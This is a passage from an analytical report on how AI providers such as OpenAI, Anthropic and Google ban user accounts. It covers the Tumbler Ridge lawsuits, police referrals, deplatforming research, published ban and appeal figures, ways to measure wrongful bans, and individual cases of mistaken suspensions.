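OpenAI is nevertheless contesting its legal responsibility. Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that the company argued in September 2026 that the lawsuits belonged in British Columbia, not California. In November it asked the judge to dismiss all 41 lawsuits, arguing that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the US, covers conversations with chatbots. One plaintiff, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. OpenAI replies that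 neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

OpenAI also wants the chat records to stay sealed and is challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026). Without the records, outsiders can't judge whether the June 2025 decision was reasonable given what the reviewers saw.

### Police referrals and the cost of a mistake

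OpenAI says the user had broken its rules. If so, the ban was not wrongful, and the failure may have been in what the company did afterwards. British Columbia asserts in its lawsuit that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the attack (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). That is possible, but it depends on what the police would have found eight months earlier and what the law would have let them do. There is much stronger evidence that the ban alone was not enough, because the shooter went on using ChatGPT.

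Another reading is that such a case gives providers a reason to ban faster and report more people, even where the evidence is weak. A company that fails to report a future killer faces lawsuits and angry ministers, but if it bans or reports an innocent person, the public will probably never hear of it.

Canada's justice minister threatened legislation unless OpenAI changed its approach, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. British Columbia Premier David Eby asked for a legal threshold for reports to the police, which he said would also protect companies from privacy complaints, paNOW reported. Two weeks after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's memo *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (2026) called for immediate regulation of chatbots.

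Others worried about the effects on innocent users. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), the law professor Michael Geist argued for more openness about companies' practices instead of more reports to the police. He told BetaKit that people would be reluctant to have Google monitor their emails and report on them. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, preferred voluntary standards developed with the police and health professionals. Its *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* warned that a strict duty to report would change what kind of company an AI provider is.

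OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter and did not disclose how many referrals led to arrests or charges. The looser criteria probably led to more referrals, but a single quarter's figure can't confirm an increase or show how often OpenAI reports people who posed no danger. If one referral in ten were mistaken, OpenAI would have reported about 20 such people in those three months.

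News outlets have described two referrals that OpenAI made earlier in 2026. In one, OpenAI reported a 25-year-old Florida man to the FBI after he described plans to rape and kill his former girlfriend, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese report based on USA Today. Police visited the woman, who had saved many of the harassing and threatening messages he had sent her. He pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years of probation. The case is good evidence that a referral can uncover a real danger, since the woman's messages confirmed the danger independently of the chats.

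The other case is less clear. Brazilian police arrested a farmer accused of discussing with ChatGPT a plan to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the child. His lawyer says he is not guilty. Rijo noted the lawyer's complaint that investigators received only the man's own messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The Florida police also received only one side of the conversation. Mistakes are harder to detect without the chatbot's replies, which could show that a user was continuing a story or answering a question it had asked.

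A user wrongly reported to the police may be questioned or jailed, which is worse than losing a service to a wrongful ban. A referral also prevents more harm than a ban, but under the threshold set out earlier, it needs stronger evidence unless the extra harm it prevents is in proportion to the extra harm an error would do. OpenAI's written policy partly reflects this difference. The company bans people for breaking its rules but refers them to the police only after a deeper investigation finds an "imminent and credible" risk to others.

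OpenAI has responded to the pressure with milder measures as well as quicker bans. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reported that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat in which a user fixates on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such endings. But a novelist or historian may trigger these measures too, and OpenAI is giving all users less detail about past mass attacks. Since July 2026, it has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. If OpenAI is mistaken, the teenager may have to convince their parents as well as the company.

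### What bans achieve on social media

Researchers know much more about bans on social media, where public posts let them compare activity before and after a removal. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Deplatforming as a Moderation Strategy on Twitter* (Jhaver, Boylston and colleagues, 2021) used more than 49 million tweets to study the removal of three influencers: Alex Jones, Milo Yiannopoulos and Owen Benjamin. Tweets about them fell by about 90% on average, and their supporters became less active and less toxic. With only three cases, the study can't rule out that public interest would have faded without the bans.

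A fall on Twitter might also mean only that people had moved elsewhere. Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2021), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, followed two communities that Reddit had restricted or banned, r/The_Donald and r/Incels, to the websites their members set up. Both communities had fewer posts, active users and newcomers after the move. But the former members of r/The_Donald showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation, so shrinking did not necessarily make the community less dangerous.

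McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues (2024) studied a much larger removal in *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter*. Twitter banned about 70,000 accounts after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Using a panel of more than 500,000 active users, the researchers compared people who had followed the banned accounts with people who had not, among other groups. The followers also shared less misinformation after the bans, and many users who had spread misinformation but were not banned left Twitter. The researchers could not determine the size of the bans' effect, because the attack also changed what people posted at the time.

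*Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2025) examined 165 bans of 101 influencers. It measured attention using Google searches and Wikipedia page views, which capture interest in influencers even after they move to another platform. Twelve months after a ban, attention was an estimated 63% lower on Google and 43% lower on Wikipedia than it would have been without the ban. Temporary bans also reduced attention.

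Together, these studies give good evidence that bans reduce the reach of public figures and communities, mainly because they lose their audience. Influencers who move to a smaller site lose most of their followers, who were their reason for posting. If they return to the old site under another name, they have to tell people who they are, which also makes them easier for the platform to find.

The large effects in the social media studies can't be carried over to AI providers, because closing a chatbot account doesn't take away an audience. A person who uses a chatbot privately has no audience, and the answers are just as useful on a new account that nobody else knows about. An influence operation does need an audience, but its followers are on X or Telegram and stay there when OpenAI closes its ChatGPT account.

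The inconvenience of starting again may keep some people who casually misuse a chatbot from opening a new account, as it kept some members of the Reddit communities from moving. But those who give up most easily are probably the least dangerous. Suppose 80% of banned users stop, and each of the 20% who persist does ten times as much harm as each of the others would have done. The ban then prevents only about 29% of the harm, so the share of users who stop can be much larger than the share of harm prevented.

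### Other providers and downloadable models

A banned user can also switch to another company, whose staff may not know about the ban. Companies exchange some information, though. OpenAI began investigating a scam operation in Cambodia after a lead from WhatsApp and later passed signals to industry partners and the authorities, according to its *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). Such exchanges work best against organised groups that leave traces on several services. A shared list of banned individuals would make switching harder, but one company's mistake could then exclude an innocent person from all of them.

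Such a list would not affect downloadable (open-weight) models, which people can run on their own or rented computers. The developer then has no account to close and can't see the conversations. The largest of these models need expensive hardware, and companies that host them for customers may set their own rules, so moving to one takes some money or skill.

A ban from every closed provider would deny a capable attacker only the most recent advances, because in late 2026 the best downloadable models are a matter of months behind the best closed ones. The research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October 2026.

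How much a ban prevents depends on whether the misuse requires the strongest model. An attacker looking for unknown flaws in well-defended software may need the strongest model available, and delaying the attacker's access by six months gives defenders time to use it first. Providers also vet some customers in this field in advance. A scammer who needs fluent messages, or a person who wants to talk about violent fantasies, can use a much older model. Bans probably prevent the least in these cases, although they still keep the provider from assisting.

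Displacement can also make a dangerous person harder to detect. If someone planning violence moves to a model on their own computer, no reviewer will see the next conversation or be able to alert the police. A provider therefore has reason to examine the most serious cases thoroughly before closing the account, and to decide at the same time whether to refer the case to the police. The risk doesn't justify continuing to serve everyone under suspicion, because the provider would then keep answering people it believed to be dangerous.

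## What providers' own ban and appeal figures show

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic closed 11.4 million accounts and reversed 42,000 bans. The reversals could be nearly all of its wrongful bans or only a small fraction, depending on how many innocent users never appealed, a number Anthropic doesn't publish. OpenAI and Google publish no comparable worldwide totals for their AI services.

### Anthropic's half-yearly totals

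Anthropic has published totals for four six-month periods on its page *System Trust and Reporting*, formerly called *Platform Security*. The counts below come from the versions last updated in February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. The last three columns are calculated from Anthropic's rounded totals.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned bans | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturned per 100 appeals | Overturned per 1,000 bans |
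|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 | 3.7 |

Bans and appeals both rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, while reversals rose about 25-fold. The overturn rate, the share of decided appeals in which the provider reverses its decision, therefore rose from about 3% to about 10.6%.

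Both percentages are approximate because Anthropic reports how many appeals users filed but not how many it had decided. The company has warned users of slow replies. If it had decided only 300,000 of the 398,000 appeals by the end of June, the overturn rate for 2026 would be 14%. Some reversals may also be of appeals filed in 2025, but users filed only 52,000 in the second half of that year. A backlog would explain the jump only if most of those appeals were still pending and later succeeded. It is also unclear whether a user who appeals twice is counted once or twice.

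### Possible reasons for the jump

Anthropic may have become stricter. In its October 2026 stock-market filing, it told investors that tighter restrictions on customers who break its rules could slow its revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). Those customers brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of the year, though a few large ones could account for most of it. User growth would also produce more bans, and Anthropic doesn't publish bans as a share of all accounts.

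A change in what Anthropic counts is a weaker explanation. In August 2025 Anthropic said it banned accounts for breaching its usage policy. By January 2026 it had added breaches of its terms of service and its policy on supported regions. If the count widened with the wording, that could help explain why bans doubled in late 2025. It can't easily explain the much larger rise in 2026, because the late 2025 figure already came with the broader wording.

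Appeals rose from about 52,000 to 398,000 as bans rose by 10 million, and the number of appeals per 100 bans hardly changed. Bulk sign-ups by spammers or competitors could easily add millions of bans, but appeals would have stayed near 52,000 if all the extra accounts had been fakes whose operators never appealed. Either many of the new bans fell on people who wanted their accounts back, or the operators of fake accounts appeal too, which takes little effort if they can automate the form.

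Child abuse material, the most serious of the common grounds for a ban, accounts for almost none of Anthropic's bans. Even if each of the company's 15,079 reports to the US clearinghouse had led to a separate ban, those bans would make up only about 0.13% of the total for the period.

The overturn rate may have risen because Anthropic made more mistakes or because its reviewers became more willing to reverse decisions. Bans may also have shifted towards grounds that are easier to disprove, such as being under 18. If 90% of appeals in 2026 had succeeded at the late-2025 rate, the other 10% would have needed a success rate of about 76% to produce the overall figure. Adults who can show identification could plausibly succeed that often.

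One faulty rule could have had the same effect. If it had wrongly closed 30,000 accounts in a week and Anthropic had restored them on appeal, that incident would account for most of the 42,000 reversals. Anthropic does not publish the breakdowns by month and by reason that would distinguish between these explanations.

### From overturned bans to wrongful bans

The overturn rate covers only bans that users appealed, and users did not appeal about 96% of account bans in 2026. Any estimate of wrongful bans therefore depends on an assumption about the bans that were not appealed.

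At one extreme, if every innocent user appealed and reviewers decided every case correctly, the 42,000 reversals are all of the wrongful bans. That is 0.37% of the total, for a precision of 99.6%. At the other extreme, if users who did not appeal were innocent as often as those who did, applying the 10.6% overturn rate to all 11.4 million bans gives about 1.2 million wrongful ones, for a precision of 89.4%.

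The gap between the estimates comes down to one unknown. Let a be the share of wrongly banned users who appeal. If reviewers make no mistakes, then:

wrongful bans = overturned bans / a

| Share of wrongly banned users who appeal | Wrongful bans, January–June 2026 | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 42,000 | 0.37% |
| 50% | 84,000 | 0.74% |
| 10% | 420,000 | 3.7% |
| 3.5% | 1.2 million | 10.6% |
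| 1% | 4.2 million | 37% |

The figure of 1.2 million is based on the assumption that innocent and guilty users are equally likely to appeal. It seems too high, since innocent people have more reason to expect an appeal to succeed. Bulk fake accounts also inflate it. If 9 million of the bans were of fake accounts whose operators never appealed, and the 10.6% rate applied only to the other 2.4 million, the estimate would fall to about 250,000.

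But the true number could be higher than 1.2 million. Someone who used a free account twice a month may not notice the ban or bother to appeal. Others may open a new account, switch to a competitor or assume that the company won't listen. The procedure can also discourage people. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* requires users to log in to the banned account before they can reach the appeal form, which is a problem for anyone who has lost the password or had the account hijacked. OpenAI tells users who lost access without receiving an email to contact its support staff. These obstacles would make innocent users less likely to appeal than guilty ones, as in the table's last row, only if they affected innocent users more, for instance if professional spammers appeal routinely and casual users don't.

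The number of wrongful bans could also be lower than 42,000, because reviewers can restore accounts that did break the rules. If they restored the accounts of 90% of the innocent users who appealed and 5% of the guilty ones, about 26,000 of the 398,000 appeals would have come from innocent users, and about 18,600 of the 42,000 restored accounts would have broken the rules. A company may also reverse a correct ban out of leniency, for example when a user who shared a login promises to stop.

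The estimate rises if reviewers wrongly rejected appeals from innocent users. If they restored the accounts of only half of the innocent users who appealed and none of the guilty, 84,000 of the appeals came from innocent people. That figure excludes innocent users who didn't appeal.

In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing in EU reporting to a "self-graded error rate". Very large platforms reversed their original decision in 39.1% of the complaints they decided in late 2025. This rate can reasonably be treated as an error rate for contested decisions if the company reviews them carefully, but not for decisions that nobody contested.

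### What OpenAI and Google publish

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives no worldwide totals for bans, appeals or reversals, although it publishes exact worldwide figures for other parts of enforcement. OpenAI received 620 government requests for user data other than content between January and June 2026, and sent 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation to the US clearinghouse. It lists uploading child abuse material among the violations egregious enough for termination, so it may well have closed tens of thousands of accounts for this alone. The number of closed accounts may be lower than the number of reports, because one user can be the subject of several.

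OpenAI publishes enforcement counts for the EU in spreadsheets that follow the Digital Services Act, but its counting rules make them hard to use as ban statistics. It files warnings under suspensions and records each action separately, so one forbidden upload that leads to a removal and a termination counts twice. The 2025 figures combine ChatGPT with OpenAI's store of customised chatbots, its developer forum and the video generator Sora. The 2024 figures include account terminations for "content-related violations", which would leave out someone who lost an account over a failed age check or an unpaid bill.

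Besides counts, EU law requires companies to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission. The section on this in the text of OpenAI's report for 2024 gives no error rate for account terminations. OpenAI wrote there that internal experts regularly review the performance of the staff who judge violations.

The only accuracy figure in that section is for the software that moderates customised chatbots. A new version scored 42% better on an internal test, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. This measure summarises how well a classifier separates good content from bad across all cut-offs, so it doesn't show how many innocent users the classifier flags at the cut-off OpenAI uses. The figure also has no direct connection to account bans.

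Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) can't fill the gaps in the company's worldwide totals. It covers only the EU and only the aspects of Claude.ai that fall under the law, and its period, May to December 2025, overlaps two of the half-years in the worldwide series. Anthropic also says the official templates are "not always suitable for a service like Claude.ai", which is a fair complaint because they were designed mainly for services where users publish content.

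Even less data is available for Gemini. Google's *EU DSA Report* for the second half of 2024 covers Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube, but not Gemini. In November 2025, Google announced that it had reduced incorrect suspensions of advertisers' accounts by over 80%, according to *Public Data. Public Sources*, a collection of company disclosures by the campaign site No AI Lockout. Google must therefore have some way of counting incorrect suspensions in its advertising business. But like Anthropic's relative figures for its classifiers, a percentage fall doesn't show how many errors remain.

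### Why self-reported accuracy is weak evidence

Better compliance with the EU templates might not produce a usable error rate either. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first reports that eight large social media platforms filed in the new standard format, covering the second half of 2025. The format requires companies to state the accuracy, precision and recall (the detection rate) of their automated moderation.

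Most of the platforms reported high precision, including X (99.8%), TikTok (97.6%) and Facebook (96%). YouTube had the lowest, at about 86% for content other than advertisements, and its recall for the same content was 0.15%. Facebook reported perfect accuracy to two decimal places but a recall of only 52%. Both figures can be true because nearly all posts are harmless, so a system that flagged nothing would also be right almost every time. Accuracy is therefore nearly useless for measuring how well a company finds rare violations.

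Other figures from the same companies are a reason for caution. Platforms must also send a record of each moderation decision to an EU database, and Trujillo and colleagues compared these records with the companies' own reports. YouTube reported taking almost 30 million actions on its own initiative against content other than advertisements, but the database held only about 170,000. Snapchat reported 19.8 million, and the database held 690,000. X labelled practically all its decisions in the database as made without automation, which the researchers considered implausible because X made them on the day the content appeared.

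A precision figure also depends on how the company decides which of its removals were right. If Anthropic counted every ban as correct unless the user appealed and won, its 2026 bans would have a precision of 99.6%, the same as in the most favourable estimate above. That figure would not show how many of the users who didn't appeal were wrongly banned.

### Measuring the error rate with a random sample

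A provider could avoid this problem by reviewing a random sample of all its bans, including those that users didn't appeal. Users' decisions about whether to appeal would then not affect the estimated error rate.

The provider should sample bans separately for each ground. If one ban in 1,000 concerned biology, a simple random sample of 2,000 bans would contain about two such cases, and the result would mostly reflect bans for fake sign-ups. The overall error rate could be very low even if the rate among scientists were high. If the provider sampled 1,000 bans on each ground, it could publish an error rate for each and an overall rate weighted by the number of bans on each ground.

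Reviewing 1,000 bans on each ground would give reasonably precise estimates. If reviewers found that 50 of the 1,000 were wrong, the estimated error rate would be 5%, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points either way. If they found none, the provider could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 0.3%. Covering ten grounds at ten minutes a case would take about 1,700 hours, less than a tenth of the time staff needed to check every flag in the earlier example.

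The reviewers should not know which accounts the provider banned, because they may defer to its decision. The provider can prevent this by removing any trace of the outcome and mixing the banned accounts with others that it flagged and then cleared. Two people should judge each case independently, since frequent disagreement would suggest that the rule itself is unclear.

Some of the cases should have known answers, so that the provider can measure the reviewers' own mistakes. These could include fake accounts that its staff set up for the purpose and accounts of adults who have since proved their age. Let r be the share of wrongful bans that reviewers recognise, and g the share of correct bans that they mistakenly call wrongful. The true share of wrongful bans is then:

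true share = (share that reviewers call wrongful − g) / (r − g)

If reviewers call 3% of the sampled bans wrongful, but they catch 90% of wrongful bans and mistakenly call 2% of valid bans wrongful, the true share of wrongful bans is about 1.1%. When wrongful bans are rare, even a low rate of reviewer mistakes can account for most of the bans they call wrongful.

Reviewers can't find facts that were never in the record, such as the client's permission in the security tester's case. So for part of the sample, the provider would need to tell users what it suspects and invite them to respond before the reviewers decide. This would reduce the uncertainty but not remove it, because some guilty users will lie and many people won't answer.

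Google keeps prompts from the Gemini API for 55 days to monitor abuse, so an audit of bans from the API would have to start within weeks or preserve the sampled records.

A single audit would also make the existing appeal figures more useful by measuring what share of wrongly banned users appeal. If reviewers found 50 wrongful bans in a representative sample and 10 of those users had appealed, that share would be about 20%. Anthropic's 42,000 reversals would then suggest roughly 210,000 wrongful bans. With only 50 cases, the estimate would be rough, and it would go out of date if the appeal process changed.

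In its report for 2024, OpenAI wrote that human raters periodically review the outputs of its automated systems for accuracy. Extending such checks to completed bans would take extra work, mainly to sample bans by the reason given and to hear from users, but no new kind of expertise. A company may hesitate to publish the results because a competitor that doesn't measure its errors can appear to make fewer of them.

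Outsiders may soon be able to check at least one provider. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, according to *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, an article by the law firm Slaughter and May. OpenAI therefore has until January 2027 to comply with the strictest set of EU obligations, which includes independent audits. It must also give approved researchers access to data for studies of systemic risks, including harm to fundamental rights. Researchers could argue that mass wrongful bans are such a risk, but it is uncertain whether regulators would agree or whether the designation covers every reason for closing a ChatGPT account.

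An auditor of AI bans would need access to the conversations themselves. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), the Appeals Centre, which settles disputes between EU users and social media platforms, often has to decide for the user by default because the platform doesn't send it the content. A default decision can't establish whether the original ban was right, and neither could an auditor who received only account numbers and violation labels. Because the conversations are private, the auditor would probably have to examine them on the provider's own systems and publish only totals.

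## Reported wrongful bans and what they cost users

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each admitted in 2026 to suspending accounts by mistake. In many other cases, a user says a ban was wrong and the company either disagrees or doesn't comment. Individual cases show how a ban goes wrong and what the user loses, which published totals don't.

### Mistakes the companies admitted

On 5 June 2026 OpenAI wrote on its status page that an issue had "caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended". It did not disclose the cause or the number of accounts.

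Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a timestamped copy of OpenAI's updates, lists the incident as "minor" and lasting 2 hours 42 minutes. Some users waited much longer. OpenAI was still finding more affected users about five hours after it first marked the incident as resolved. In its last update, nearly 17 hours after the first, OpenAI wrote that the suspended users had their access back.

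Other people who lost accounts at about that time say OpenAI rejected their appeals with form letters. In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, the user rvarella reported getting a ban email on 5 June and then an automated rejection of their appeal. A support agent confirmed there had been "a known issue" and suggested a second appeal, which rvarella said the system would not accept. The agent later wrote that the appropriate team had reviewed the account and would not change the outcome, and closed the thread.

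OpenAI admits wrongly suspending accounts on 5 June, so a ban from that day is more likely than usual to be a mistake. But OpenAI presumably also closed some accounts that day for good reason. Rvarella denied the activity mentioned in the email and did not understand the accusation. OpenAI would not say more, so outsiders can't tell whether Rvarella's ban was a mistake.

In *OpenAI False Ban on June 7, Appeal Denied on June 9*, Zeppeli described a ban that came a day after OpenAI's final update, so it may have been unrelated to the bug. Zeppeli had used Codex for what the post calls very basic coding. By Zeppeli's account, OpenAI refused the first appeal after two days and the second instantly, which would have left no time for a person to read the second. A support agent later wrote that a specialised team was reviewing the case.

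OpenAI's *Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription* (2026) records a different problem, about ten hours of trouble with subscriptions that began on 25 June. Users also reported bans at the time, but the notice mentions only cancelled subscriptions. A user whose subscription is cancelled may lose paid features but keep the account, so the notice is not an admission of a second round of wrongful suspensions.

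On 17 April 2026, Anthropic mistakenly cut off a whole company, banning more than 60 Claude accounts at Belo, a financial technology firm. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reported that the email announcing the ban referred vaguely to the usage policy, and that Belo could appeal only through a Google form. Belo got its accounts back after 15 hours. Anthropic said "It was a false positive", according to Business Today (2026).

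The best-known case involved Google. On 28 November, a developer named Noah posted on X that Google had disabled his account. Sharma (2026) reported in *A Google account ban just went viral* that Antigravity, Google's coding tool, had asked Noah for an identity check and that he lost the account while trying to complete it. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google Admits Viral Account Ban Was a Mistake*, Google alleged in its notice that someone had used the account alongside several others to break its policies, and that a bot might have created it. Google would consider deleting the account from 24 October 2027 unless Noah resolved the suspension.

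Google restored the account within a day. It called the suspension "a mistake on our part" by systems that look for hijacked accounts, and said it had nothing to do with AI usage. IANS's *Account disabling was mistake, not linked to Gemini and Antigravity* (2026) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also blamed automated security signals. Noah thought the cause was that he had activated a trial after leaving the account unused for a long time. If so, Google mistook an ordinary way of trying a new product for fraud.

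Google then changed Antigravity's terms. A user who breaches them can now lose access to the tool, but the breach will have "no impact on your broader Google account" (Sharma, 2026, *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy*). This would not have helped Noah, because Google had not suspended him for breaching those terms. Google also promised to let more people restore a suspended account themselves by verifying it with a text message, which is more relevant to his case.

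### Publicity and the speed of a remedy

Noah had help that most users don't get. Millions of people saw his post, and Logan Kilpatrick, who works at Google DeepMind, publicly promised, "we will fix, you have my word". Kilpatrick also contacted Ed Andersen, a developer whose complaint about a frozen Google payments account reached a very large audience through Elon Musk and Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games.

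Belo's complaint also spread widely before Anthropic restored the accounts, although Tom's Hardware cautioned that outsiders can't know whether the bad publicity led it to do so. *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, a post on the forum Hacker News by alpinisme, an employee of an agricultural technology company, describes a Monday when about 70 people at the company woke up to suspension emails. The company filled in the appeal form and messaged an Anthropic employee who had commented on Belo's case, but a day and a half later it had heard nothing.

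While asking OpenAI for help, rvarella wrote, "I don't have thousands of followers to make noise." A user whose post nobody shares has only the appeal form. Kilpatrick's promise came in reply to another developer's alarmed repost, so public attention clearly got Noah's case in front of someone who could act on it. These cases are too few to measure how much publicity speeds things up, and the complaints that spread may also be the ones where the mistake is easiest to see.

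### Google's restrictions on Antigravity users

Many of the developers whom Google blocked in February 2026 for connecting Antigravity to outside software objected that they hadn't known about the rule or that the penalty was too harsh, but did not deny breaking it.

Many of the affected users had run OpenClaw, an open-source agent that carries out tasks on a person's computer, and logged it in through their Google subscriptions. Varun Mohan, who leads Google's Antigravity, said that "malicious usage" had badly degraded the service for everyone else and that Google needed to stop it quickly, VentureBeat reported. He acknowledged that some of these users hadn't known they were breaking the terms, and promised them a way to regain access.

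Google said that it had cut off only Antigravity, but several users said that they had lost their whole Google accounts. PiunikaWeb (2026) described an email notifying one of them of the loss, which cited a policy violation without mentioning OpenClaw. The email is good evidence that this person lost the account but weak evidence of the reason, because Google also closes accounts over security signals unrelated to AI.

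Google said in November that it normally warns people before disabling a service, but a subscriber wrote in *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, a thread on its developer forum, that there had been no warning. Google may have made an exception in February because its service was overloaded, or its practice may have changed since November.

In *Appeal for API access disabled / Lost access to gemini-cli/Antigravity*, Google's staff later announced an automatic restoration of all the affected accounts. One user, vrbarros, had been sure that Google was wrong. In *Suspended from Antigravity & Gemini Code Assist*, vrbarros wrote that they used no third-party tools or unofficial extensions, and suspected that running several chats at once had looked like a bot. When Google's staff asked for details, vrbarros mentioned a browser extension that tracked how much of their usage allowance was left.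 The staff replied that the extension had been contacting Google's service in the background, which the terms forbade, and that the flag was accurate. Vrbarros later reported that the problem was solved, presumably by the automatic restoration.

So a user can sincerely claim to be innocent and still have broken the rule as the company interprets it. A restored account doesn't prove the ban was a mistake either. Google let this user back but maintained that the flag was correct.

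Vague notices made things worse. In a forum post titled *Appeal*, a developer said they had assumed OpenClaw was the problem, admitted to using it and got access back in three days. Google then suspended the developer again. The real cause was another extension, which had been sending messages automatically all along. If Google had named the extension the first time, the developer could have removed it, and Google would have had one appeal to process instead of two. In *False Positive ToS Restriction Appeal*, a Google AI Pro subscriber complained that the appeal form had a checkbox but no space for an explanation.

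### OpenAI's closures in November 2026

From 7 November 2026, users on Reddit and OpenAI's forum reported that their accounts had suddenly stopped working. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) treated the reports as unverified. Most of the users it cited said they got no email beforehand. OpenAI published no announcement or count of affected accounts, according to 每经网's *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026), a brief from a Chinese business news site.

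凤凰网's *ChatGPT突现封号风波，200美元Pro用户也遭殃* (2026), from another Chinese news site, described a few cases. One user reported a sudden ban despite paying $200 a month for ChatGPT Pro, belonging to an OpenAI access programme for trusted cybersecurity professionals and protecting the account with a physical security key. The user suspected that the ban came from connecting through VPNs, services that make a person appear to be somewhere else, but OpenAI did not confirm this.

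OpenAI told another Pro user that their account was connected to one it had closed earlier. The user denied ever having a second account, and OpenAI rejected the appeal in about an hour. Nobody can prove that they don't own another account, especially if the company won't identify it.

新浪网's *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026) described the bans as a crackdown on abuse. It said they hit hardest the accounts bought at low regional prices, registered in bulk, sharing a payment card or device, reselling API credit, or suspected of distillation (using one model's answers to train another). The article draws partly on internet users' comments and gives no evidence for this list. But it reported that OpenAI had begun limiting the number of paid accounts per device a few days earlier and had published a help page on card and device limits. Enforcement against resellers is therefore a plausible explanation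 for at least some of the bans.

It would also explain some complaints from people who say they did nothing wrong, since a family that pays for several subscriptions with one card and shares a laptop may look a lot like a small reseller. 凤凰网 rightly cautioned that the known cases don't prove that OpenAI acted against all these accounts at once, or that it made mistakes.

### Bans with no explanation or a contradictory one

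In *I was banned from Claude for scaffolding a CLAUDE.md file*, a developer describes running two copies of Claude. One wrote a file of standing instructions for new projects, and the other worked under those instructions. Whenever the second copy made a mistake, the developer pasted the error into the first. The first copy eventually started writing its instructions in capital letters, and Anthropic then disabled the account.

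The developer guesses that the file looked like prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text given to a model. Anthropic didn't answer the appeal or a message to its support staff, so nobody outside the company can check that guess. It refunded the €220 monthly fee. Anthropic's current consumer terms don't provide for a refund after a breach, so the refund may mean that the company didn't think the developer had breached them, or it may have been goodwill.

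OpenAI did reply to the user who posted *Account Deactivated* (2026), but its replies contradict each other. According to the user, OpenAI closed the account on 9 July 2026, then wrote that this was an error and that it would restore access. Two days later it wrote that it was upholding its decision "to issue a warning", while the account was still closed. If the user quoted these messages correctly, at least one was wrong, whatever the user had done. The reference to a warning suggests that OpenAI sent the wrong template.

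### Errors in age and identity checks

An adult loses an account over age only if the provider mistakes them for a child and they then fail the check meant to correct the mistake. As an illustration, suppose a company wrongly suspects 1 in 200 of its 40 million adult users of being children. If 95% of those adults prove their age, the other 10,000 would lose their accounts.

These failures would affect some users more than others. Seamus wrote on a forum for blind and low-vision users that a face check had failed for him. The check requires a camera to recognise a face, and someone who can't see the screen may have trouble lining their face up. A company could report that nearly everyone passes its check even if most blind users failed it.

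Users may also lose their accounts after passing an identity check. In October 2026, holders of Russian passports reported that Anthropic had suspended them after they submitted their documents, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026), which drew on reporting by the news outlet Meduza. One was a subscriber in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude, and had a four-year visa. Anthropic had charged the subscriber two days before the suspension. Users in Georgia and Armenia reported similar experiences.

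If Anthropic suspended these people for their nationality, the bans would go beyond its published rules, which restrict where people use Claude and do not exclude Russian citizens. The timing gives reason to suspect this, but Anthropic asks for identification partly when an account already looks suspicious, so people who have just been checked are probably more likely than others to lose their accounts, whatever their nationality. An unauthenticated message that one user in Georgia reportedly received supports this second explanation, since it cited "a large number of signals" of policy violations and said that staff had reviewed them.

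Anthropic could settle the question by taking users who live in the same place and comparing how often it suspends them after an identity check, grouped by the country that issued their document. If it suspended Russians in New Zealand much more often than other foreigners there whose accounts had been flagged for similar reasons, nationality would be the likely reason.

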